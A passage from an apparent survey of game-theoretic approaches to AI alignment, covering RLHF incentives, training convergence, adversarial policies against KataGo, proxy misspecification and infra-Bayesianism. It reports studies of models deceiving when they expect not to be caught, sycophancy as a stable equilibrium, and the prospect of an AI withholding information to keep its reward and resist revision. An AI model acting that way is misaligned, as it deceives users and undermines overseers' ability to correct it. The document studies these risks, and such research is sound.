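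In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group when there were no charges. Charging the groups made honesty the choice with the highest payoff in every case, including in a second task on summaries. The researchers tested only these two kinds of lie and chose the final model from a limited set of blends.

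Charges make sense for customers who share the cost of a model, but less for annotators, whom developers pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) looks instead for training methods that remove the incentive to lie. It calls a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It also defines a weaker version that allows a small gain.

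## What the guarantees have in common and whether training reaches them

| Formulation | Players and payoffs | Who knows what | Solution | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Human and robot, shared payoff | Only the human knows the payoff | Robot's best reply to the human | The robot gains by letting the human switch it off | The robot is uncertain and the human rarely errs |
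| Assistance game | Human and assistant, shared payoff | Only the human knows the goal | Best pair of policies, or best reply to a fixed human model | Highest average payoff over possible goals | The model of the human is accurate |
| Adversarial training | Classifier and attacker, zero-sum | The attacker sees the classifier | Min-max, classifier first | Bounded error under every allowed change | Real attacks stay within the allowed changes |
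| Attacker and defender language models | Fully or partly opposed payoffs | Only the attacker knows the intent | Nash equilibrium | Safe answers to all requests, by the judge's standard | The judge is right and the attacker can send anything |
| Robust reward optimisation | Policy and Nature, zero-sum | Nature sees the policy | Minimax loss or regret | Bounded loss or regret for every reward in the set | The true reward is in the set |
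| Nash learning | Two policies, zero-sum | Both face the same preference model | Nash equilibrium | Wins at least half the time against any policy | The preference model matches people's preferences |
| Debate and prover–verifier games | Debaters or provers who want to convince a judge | The judge knows least | Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium | Correct answers win | The judge has no systematic errors and flaws can be found |
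| Competing providers | Each provider has its own payoff | Providers know more than the user | Nash equilibrium among providers | The user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider | A weighted sum of the providers' payoffs matches the user's |

In the common-payoff games, the machine defers or helps because the human's actions are evidence about the payoff, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the machine models the human. The zero-sum games limit the worst case, but only over the attacks, rewards or preferences the designer allowed for. Designers set up debate and competition so that self-interested players reveal the truth, but debate requires a judge who evaluates the last step correctly, and competition requires a user who can compare the providers.

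These assumptions concern things outside the model being trained, such as people, possible attacks and judges. More training does not make them true, so developers need separate evidence for them. A small error in a preference model weakens the guarantee only slightly, but a tiny error in an assumed discount rate or one false belief held by a debate judge can remove it entirely.

Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply to solutions of the games, so a trained model has them only if training gets close to a solution.

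### Circling the equilibrium

Training usually changes each player's policy a little at a time, in the direction that raises its payoff. In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. The first player wins 4*xy* on average, so steps of size η give

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4\eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 4\eta\, x_t,$$

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+16\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

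If the second player shows heads too often, the first moves towards heads to match. The second then moves towards tails, the first follows, and the pair circles the equilibrium at *x* = *y* = 0. Each step takes them slightly further from it. With η = 0.05, players who start at a distance of 0.1 are 0.187 away after 32 steps, which is about one full circle. With infinitely small steps, the distance would never change.

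In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that this happens with a family of learning rules in which each player favours the actions that would have earned most so far, with a penalty on extreme policies. In continuous time, if the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, whatever the penalty. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how multiplicative weights, a common rule of this kind, pushes the players towards extreme policies when run in discrete steps, even when the equilibrium is fully mixed.

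The players' average policies do converge. Suppose that, over many rounds, neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round with any single fixed policy. Then the first player cannot earn more than its actual average payoff plus ε against the second player's average policy. The same holds with the players reversed, so the duality gap of the two average policies is at most 2ε. The learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied bring ε to zero even while the policies keep cycling.

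This average is hard to use with neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. A developer would instead have to store many old versions and pick one at random for each use. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats convergence of the final policy, called last-iterate convergence, as a requirement for language models.

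The extragradient method, which EGPO uses for Nash learning, converges in this stronger sense. In the matching pennies example, it reduces the distance from 0.1 to 0.053 in 32 steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists it as one of several methods that converge this way in zero-sum games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn convergence of the average into convergence of the final policy for a large family of games.

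Convergence can still be slow when each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the error of the final policy then shrinks no faster than *T*^(−1/4) over *T* rounds, while the error of the average policy can shrink as *T*^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average policy and at least 100 million for the final policy. Matching pennies illustrates why. As one player approaches equal odds, heads and tails become almost equally good for the other, so the payoffs carry less information about how to improve.

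### Exploitability

A flat training curve does not show that a policy is near equilibrium. Exploitability, which is half the duality gap, measures this directly:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big].$$

*J* is the first player's expected payoff, so exploitability is a perfect opponent's average winnings when it plays each side half the time. In matching pennies, exploitability is |*x*| + |*y*|, which is 0 at equilibrium and 1 if each player always shows the same face.

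Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed it exactly for policies from about 7,000 training runs. The five games were a dice game and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, each with roughly 6 to 27 million situations that a player could distinguish. Researchers had long believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in such games because of cycling, so they had built special algorithms from game theory. But when all the algorithms were tuned, PPO and two similar general-purpose methods matched or beat the special ones, using a larger reward for randomness than is usual in single-player tasks. This is encouraging for AI developers, who already use such methods, though four of the five games were similar.

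Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a language model. The usual substitute is to freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. A successful opponent proves that the policy is exploitable, while an unsuccessful one may just have been too weak. *GARIP* (2026) used this test on several board games and found that simple self-play did well in a game where it did not cycle. But on an 11 × 11 connection game, new opponents beat the policies from every training method 89% to 96% of the time.

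Training can fail to reach an optimal policy even when one certainly exists, as it does in Go, which has exact payoffs, fixed rules and a finite set of moves. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. The opponent was not a good Go player, and human experts could copy the trick.

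Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to fix the weakness with nine rounds of attack and defence. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, beat that defender 81% of the time when the defender searched 512 positions per move. More search made this attack less effective, though another attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536. Replacing the network's architecture did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that shares the program's blind spots never exploits them.

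So a correct payoff and an enormous amount of self-play are not enough to produce a policy that is hard to exploit. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that stable, large-scale self-play between attackers and defenders improved robustness on held-out tests. The Go results are a reason to test such defenders against attackers trained from scratch after the defence is fixed.

### How hard the general problem is

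A contest between two neural networks may have no equilibrium in their weights. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard when the payoff lacks the curvature the minimax theorem requires.

An easier target is a local min-max point, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving its choice a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is small enough compared with ε, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. The class also includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

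Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points can need exponentially many queries as the number of variables grows. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single loss does not have this problem, because gradient descent lowers the loss with every suitably small step and so cannot cycle. When one player tries to lower a quantity that the other tries to raise, no quantity has to fall steadily, so the players can cycle.

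The original hardness proof required constraints that tied the players' choices together. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player freely picks its own numbers between 0 and 1. These worst-case results make it very unlikely that an efficient method exists for every payoff function, but training can still succeed in a particular game.

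*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) shows that training can reach an approximate equilibrium in one class of games, where the payoff is convex in the minimising network's outputs and concave in the maximising network's outputs, but not in their weights. Two sufficiently wide two-layer networks do so with high probability if they start from suitable random weights and update in turn. Simultaneous updates can diverge in such games.

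The required width grows with *n*³/*d*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the size of each input. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that ratio is about 40 billion. The theorem supports the idea that large networks make these games easier, but it does not cover the networks that developers train. The non-convergence result described earlier shows that taking turns can also fail when each side moves all the way to its best reply, at least for linear classifiers with enough non-robust features.

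### Which equilibrium training reaches

Training can converge and still reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose each hunter believes the other will hunt the deer with probability *q*. Hunting the deer then has an expected payoff of 2*q* and hunting hares a payoff of 1, so a hunter goes after the deer only if *q* is above ½. If both start with a probability of 0.4 and adjust gradually, they end up hunting hares, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

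If the hunters share the total catch, hunting the deer is worth 1 + 3*q* and hunting hares is worth 2 − *q*, so the threshold drops to ¼. A common payoff therefore makes the better equilibrium easier to reach, but players who start below the threshold still don't reach it.

The same problem affects assistance games and prover–verifier games. The main theorems about assistance games describe only the best pair of policies, and in prover–verifier games the verifier may end up ignoring every message. The theorem about competing providers is stronger in this respect because it holds in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game.

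In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same expected payoffs, so every equilibrium strategy gives a player the same guarantee. The equilibria can still differ in ways that matter to users. If people are evenly split between answers X and Y, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the preference game, so the game provides no incentive to change a model that starts out giving X 90% of the time.

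Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this for an algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights. Its final policy converges to the equilibrium closest to the starting policy in KL divergence, so starting from equal probabilities gives the most evenly spread equilibrium. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability, which is unrealistic for a language model because gibberish that loses to every sensible answer has zero probability at any equilibrium.

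### Where the theory is firm

In their 2026 survey, Cai and colleagues conclude that work on learning from preferences has stronger formal guarantees than much of the work on social interaction, simulation and long-term change. Their comparison of 60 methods, grouped by topic, supports this. The table counts methods by the strongest kind of convergence result listed for each, whether proved or experimental.

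| Topic | Methods | Final policy | Average policy | Existence of a solution only | None listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 14 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Conflicting preferences | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Interaction, such as attack and defence | 16 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Change over time | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Self-RedTeam is one of the eight interaction methods with no convergence result, so its safety theorem describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. Cai and colleagues add that many such methods require a lot of compute and are sensitive to training details. For some of the simulations, convergence may not be a sensible goal.

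### Advice that helps both sides

Some conflicts between safety aims would remain even if training worked perfectly. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that advises a defender and an attacker without being able to tell them apart. A chatbot is in this position when someone asks how to recognise a colleague's attempts to upset them, since a bully could ask the same question.

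In their first model, the defender and attacker play a zero-sum game that may be too large for them to solve. Theorem 2 states that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender compute its best policy.
- In at least one game, the attacker cannot compute its own best policy.
- Both sides receive the same advice and can interpret it.

The proof shows how to work out one side's best policy from the other's. Suppose a guard can protect one of two buildings, and a robbery causes a loss of 2 at the first building or 1 at the second if that building is unguarded. The guard should protect the first building with probability 2/3. A thief who learns this will find both buildings equally attractive, and needs to solve only one more equation to find the best mixture, which is to rob the first building with probability 1/3. Larger games require solving a system of linear equations,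 which is thought to be easier than solving the game from scratch. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve such systems and is at least as capable as the defender.

A guard who follows the advice loses at most 2/3 on average, whatever the thief knows. If the advice is public, the guard gives up only the chance to profit from the thief's mistakes. The theorem's first condition requires the advice to help in every game, so the theorem does not rule out advice that is nearly always sufficient for defenders and often useless to attackers.

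A second model concerns facts that only the AI system knows. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. Without advice, each gets ½ on average. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises the defender's share to ¾, but telling both leaves it at ½. In other games, publishing only some facts helps the defender. If half of the possible facts are useful only to the defender and half only to the attacker, publishing only those useful to the defender can raise the defender's payoff from ½ to ¾, while publishing everything gains nothing.

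When the game is not zero-sum, an informed and well-meaning adviser can make the defender worse off. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an adviser, the attacker chooses a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An adviser who can prove the defender's strength will do so when the defender is strong, because this prevents any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser could avoid this by committing never to reveal anything.

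Mattsson and colleagues suggest several ways around the first theorem. Developers can restrict a model to vetted users, have it ask questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker, or encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it. They can also make the advice less precise, though this makes it less useful to honest users. An attacker may still pass the vetting or imitate a defender for several conversations if the advice is valuable enough, so the protection depends on what the system can verify and how hard it is to imitate a defender.

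## The objection that the objective may be wrong

An equilibrium is good only as measured by the payoffs written into the game. If those payoffs are wrong, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee performance on the wrong objective. A defender whose answers are safe by the judge's standard may still harm people, and a policy with little regret on the learned reward may score poorly on the reward people care about. Solving the game more thoroughly can then make the outcome worse. The equilibrium's stability also makes the error harder to correct, because no player gains by deviating alone.

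The objection matters less in games where the right outcome is clear. People can check whether a photograph has the right label, and the rules of Go determine who won. The objection matters more for an assistant, because there is no comparable way to check whether a payoff matches what people want from it.

An objective can fail in three ways. The payoff may omit something people value. Every hypothesis the agent considers about the world may be false. Or, even if the developers wrote the right payoff, training may produce a system that does not pursue it.

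### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the first fault. The world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

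Suppose the true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, subject to the budget *a* + *b* = 2, and the proxy counts only *a*.

| *a* | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.92 |
| 1.9999 | 0.0001 | −8.52 |

A robot that starts at *a* = 0.5 raises the true value at first. Once *a* passes 1, every gain in the proxy lowers the true value, which falls without limit as *b* approaches 0. Moving *a* from 1.9 to 1.99 raises the proxy by 0.09 and lowers the true value by 2.26. The robot reduces *b* because doing so frees resources for *a*, even though the proxy doesn't reward reducing *b* itself.

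The general condition, given in Theorem 2 of the paper, is that for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact. Here this means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or leaves the person below *u*. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leaves the person with at most *u*, however low *u* is.

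The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy utility among those worth at least *u*. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. Every state with a higher proxy utility than the starting state is worth less than *u*, so a robot that keeps optimising must end up in a state worth less than *u*.

Both conditions matter. If *b* could not fall below 0.1, the loss in the example would stop at −1.66. If the true value were *a* + *b*, moving resources from one to the other would do no harm.

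Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising the two rewarded attributes gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The unlimited loss of Theorem 2 cannot occur here, because reducing diversity and well-being below zero frees nothing for the rewarded attributes.

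Reviewers raised a similar concern about how far the theorem applies to real settings (NeurIPS, *Consequences of Misaligned AI, Meta Review*, 2020). The theorem is best read as a warning about powerful optimisers that can sacrifice almost anything to increase the proxy. Current systems usually face limits that the theorem's model leaves out.

A payoff can also go wrong by rewarding too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate position, in addition to the reward for reaching the goal. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal must then spend a long time in a state with little reward. The agent therefore gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate position forever.

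### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied the same problem with human workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can foresee every circumstance, some terms cost too much to draft, and courts cannot verify whether others were met. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so better engineering alone will not remove the gaps.

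One result from this field is that strong incentives can be worse than weak ones. If an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, paying generously for that task draws effort away from the other. In the example above, an agent with no incentive to depart from an even split produces more value than one rewarded for *a*.

Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and custom supply the missing terms. A contract to paint a house need not forbid painting over the windows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in this way. Language models have learned many such norms from human writing, which makes the idea more practical than it was in 2019. But a system can still break a norm it has learned when training rewards something narrower.

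### A wrong model that its own data confirm

An agent with the right payoff can still choose badly if none of its hypotheses fits the world, as when an assistant has the wrong model of the human. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out where learning leads such an agent.

Let *Q*(·|*x*) be the true distribution of results after action *x*, and let *Q*_θ(·|*x*) be the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. If the agent's policy σ takes action *x* with probability σ(*x*), the misfit of θ is

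$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

A policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under a belief that puts all its probability on the hypotheses with the smallest misfit. In a game with several players, each player's policy must meet this condition. The players' beliefs need only be the best available to them, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs. Misfit counts only for actions the agent takes, so the policy determines the evidence that supports it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that each of their finite games has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to one.

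In one example, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. Performances vary at random around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and feedback has no effect. But the instructor ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, students do 0.8 better on average after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. Criticism appears to work, so the instructor uses more of it. Suppose misleading feedback lowers the instructor's utility by twice the performance's distance from the average. At equilibrium, the instructor criticises about 81% of performances, many of them good, and criticism still appears to work because students continue to do better on average after it.

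Wrong models can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. This worker learns the correct marginal rate at their actual income and works the right amount. A worker who instead confuses the marginal rate with the average rate works too much.

Including the truth among the hypotheses does not guarantee that the agent finds it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives examples in which the true belief is an equilibrium, but so are many false beliefs. An agent that never takes a particular action may never learn what that action would have done.

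### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, a system can agree or give an honest correction. Raters approve agreement with probability *p*_S and honesty with probability *p*_H. The system, however, treats approval as a single scale on which agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent raters who like both. If it agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

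$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree when θ\* is above ½.

Suppose raters approve honesty 80% of the time and agreement 60% of the time. A system that always agrees arrives at θ\* = 0.6, infers that raters would approve honesty only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. A system that is always honest arrives at θ\* = 0.2 and stays honest. The first system would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before its belief changed enough to favour honesty.

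| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Result with a correct model | Result with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 60% | Honest | Either can persist |
| 40% | 20% | Honest | Can alternate |
| 40% | 60% | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

With a correct model, honesty only has to win more approval than agreement. With the wrong model, raters must also approve honesty more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. In the third row, each response produces data that favour the other. (A system that agrees exactly a quarter of the time is at equilibrium there, but Xu and colleagues consider only unmixed policies.)

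The researchers tested models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model chose between agreement and honesty 50 times in a row and could see its last ten choices and their rewards. The researchers varied the approval rates for agreement and honesty. Models were almost never sycophantic when approval of honesty was high and approval of agreement was low. Results varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and models switched choices most often when both were low.

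This is the predicted pattern, but a much simpler rule would produce something similar. A model that repeats whatever just won approval, and switches after disapproval, would also switch most when both rates are low, without modelling the raters. The tests also left the models' weights unchanged and used the history in the prompt as a substitute for learning, whereas the theory is about behaviour that emerges from RLHF. They did not check the theory's central assumption, that a language model cannot represent approval of honesty and approval of agreement separately.

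A second experiment tested deception, with a reward of 10 for honesty, 100 for undetected deception and −100 for detected deception. Deception therefore had the higher expected reward only if the chance of detection was below 0.45. Models prompted to believe that this chance was at most 0.1 deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models prompted to believe that it was at least 0.9 almost never deceived, even when detection never happened. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design what a system is able to believe instead of relying on rewards. But a model that follows an instruction about what to believe may still be able to learn otherwise. The pessimistic models were also honest only because they overestimated the risk of being caught, which is a poor reason to trust them.

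### A system that does not pursue its objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name the third fault's opposite the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption": the belief that a trained model really does optimise its objective. They argue that it is almost surely false, even for a perfect objective, because three errors separate the trained model from the best possible one:

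- **Approximation error:** the network cannot represent the best possible behaviour exactly.
- **Estimation error:** the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops before it finds the network that fits those data best.

They assume that no error is negative. The last one can be, because stopping early sometimes improves results on new data, as it did in adversarial training. But the total cannot be negative, so their conclusion still holds.

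Estimation error is the most worrying of the three because it can change what the model learns to pursue, as it did with the mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese. A deployed system can also change the situations it encounters, as when recommendations alter what people want to watch.

These errors show that a gap exists, but a small gap may do little harm. The argument that it is dangerous relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a proxy scores 1,000 policies. It correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 10, but gives 50 to the remaining one, which is worth nothing. The average error is only 0.05, yet picking the highest-scoring policy selects the worthless one.

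Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which compares the frequency of extreme errors with that of extremely good outcomes. If extreme errors are rarer, more optimisation keeps helping. As they become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, in some cases without limit.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in any respect that the objective ignores. This is their judgement, as the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. They call for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. But for the same reason, nobody knows where to set the limit. As with reward over-optimisation, finding the turning point requires a more reliable measure than the training reward, and developers have none for the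 hardest goals.

The faults can also partly cancel each other out. In the example with *a* and *b*, a robot that pursues its proxy imperfectly and stops near *a* = 1 does far more good than one that pursues it perfectly.

### Uncertainty about the payoff

Supporters of assistance games reply that designers should not give the machine a fixed payoff. A robot that is uncertain whether *b* matters has a reason to ask before reducing it. This answers the first fault well as long as the robot's hypotheses include the omitted value, and robust regret has the same limit. If they do not include it, the robot behaves like Carey's, which could not learn that a programmer had reversed a sign.

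Enlarging the set of possible payoffs to cover every omission does not work either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who assumes the worst about how the robot will treat the omitted attributes. Because the robot might destroy a huge amount of one of them for a tiny gain in the proxy, this person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get useful results only by assuming an "efficient" robot, which never wastes what it takes from the omitted attributes.

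### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the second fault. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set it out in a series of posts, and Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about it. Each of an ordinary Bayesian agent's hypotheses gives a probability to everything that might happen, and the agent's main guarantees hold only if one of those hypotheses is true. This is unrealistic, partly because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex.

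*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem using the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias. The coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run. More data never corrects this error.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set, as in distributionally robust optimisation, but it also has a rule for learning over time. Such a rule is hard to design because the distribution that is worst overall may not be the worst after an observation, so the agent could abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesian updating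 avoids this by keeping track of the expected payoff under each distribution in the situations that did not occur.

In the same post's main example, a predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the bets expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega foresees both the answers and the bets, and asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong if it can. The Bayesian is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and so loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian allows for every way Omega might choose and declines to bet. A Bayesian could decline too, but only by including a hypothesis that connects Omega's choice to the bets.

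The method still requires the truth to lie in one of the sets. An agent in the deception experiment that believed the chance of detection was between 0.1 and 0.6 would plan for 0.6, expect −20 from deception and choose honesty. An agent that considered only chances below 0.1 would expect at least 80 from deception and would deceive. Infra-Bayesianism therefore helps an agent whose hypotheses are incomplete more than one whose hypotheses are all wrong. It also takes the payoff as given, so it does not protect against a payoff that omits something unless the designer separately adds uncertainty about the payoff.

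Practical work has only begun. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the first working agent of this kind, which had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. It also chose correctly in a game where a predictor responds to the agent's policy, much like the follower in a Stackelberg game. But the agent handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works for anything like a language model.

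### Keeping the objective open to revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who can replace the proxy while the robot works. At *a* = 0.5, a small extra amount of resources adds three times as much value when spent on *a* as on *b*, so *a* is a good proxy for the moment. At *a* = 1, it adds the same value whether spent on *a* or *b*, and the person should change the proxy or stop the robot. If the robot is efficient and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, every step raises the true value. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, the process can reach the best possible state.

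This works only if the person can tell which attributes matter most at each point and the robot does not interfere with the revisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that workers often demand payment for changing a contract, and that a capable AI system might likewise withhold information to keep its original reward. Revision therefore depends on solving the problem the off-switch game was meant to address.

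If people do keep control, revision can help with all three faults, because they can respond to bad behaviour without knowing its cause. It is the only one of these replies that deals with a system that does not pursue its payoff. But revision happens after the bad behaviour has occurred, so it cannot undo irreversible harm. People may also not notice a problem, and retraining introduces new errors.

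### Doubts about a single true objective

All the replies so far assume that people have a true utility function, which the objective may fail to match. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption, citing Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single scale represents human values completely, and the hidden goal θ in an assistance game does not exist. Choices are also ambiguous evidence of values, because a person may pick the same option out of conviction, whim or conformity.

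Less philosophical evidence also supports this objection. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people systematically violate the axioms that a utility function requires. For groups, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's assessment of their own utility, so someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue.

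A system can keep several objectives separate and rule out any option that is worse than another on all of them. Spizzirri answers that the system must still choose among the remaining options, whether by hidden weights, arbitrarily or by asking a person every time. This seems too quick, because if two options are truly incomparable, picking either one violates no ranking, so an arbitrary choice between them need not be misaligned. Nash learning also avoids a single scale, since it needs only comparisons, but it replaces that scale with majority preference, which is itself a judgement about whose values count.

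Spizzirri rejects only those written objectives that stop changing in response to the system they govern, and admits that it is unclear whether anyone can build ones that keep changing. One of the paper's examples suggests that an assistant that has won its users' trust may get them to consent to things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval of a revised objective would then be weak evidence that the revision was an improvement.

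## The objection that many errors are not strategic

Many failures of AI systems don't come from an agent pursuing a payoff, whether correctly or wrongly specified. A programmer leaves a bug in the code, a sensor returns noise, a model receives an input unlike its training data, or a long chain of reasoning becomes incoherent. Nobody chose these failures, so a game has no player to assign them to. Developers who focus on an imagined opponent may therefore miss them.

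Accidents such as bugs also differ from attacks in that they do not shift to whatever weaknesses a defence leaves open. Knowing how often each kind of accident happens is therefore useful, but worst-case optimisation does not use that information.

### Games without a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a version of this objection to the literature on image classifiers. They found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues called the games "toy games" because they matched no specific threat. They, in turn, classified attackers by the inputs each may submit and looked for a real example of each kind.

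| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
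| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

Papers often motivated the usual rules with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. The usual limit on the size of changes is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change.

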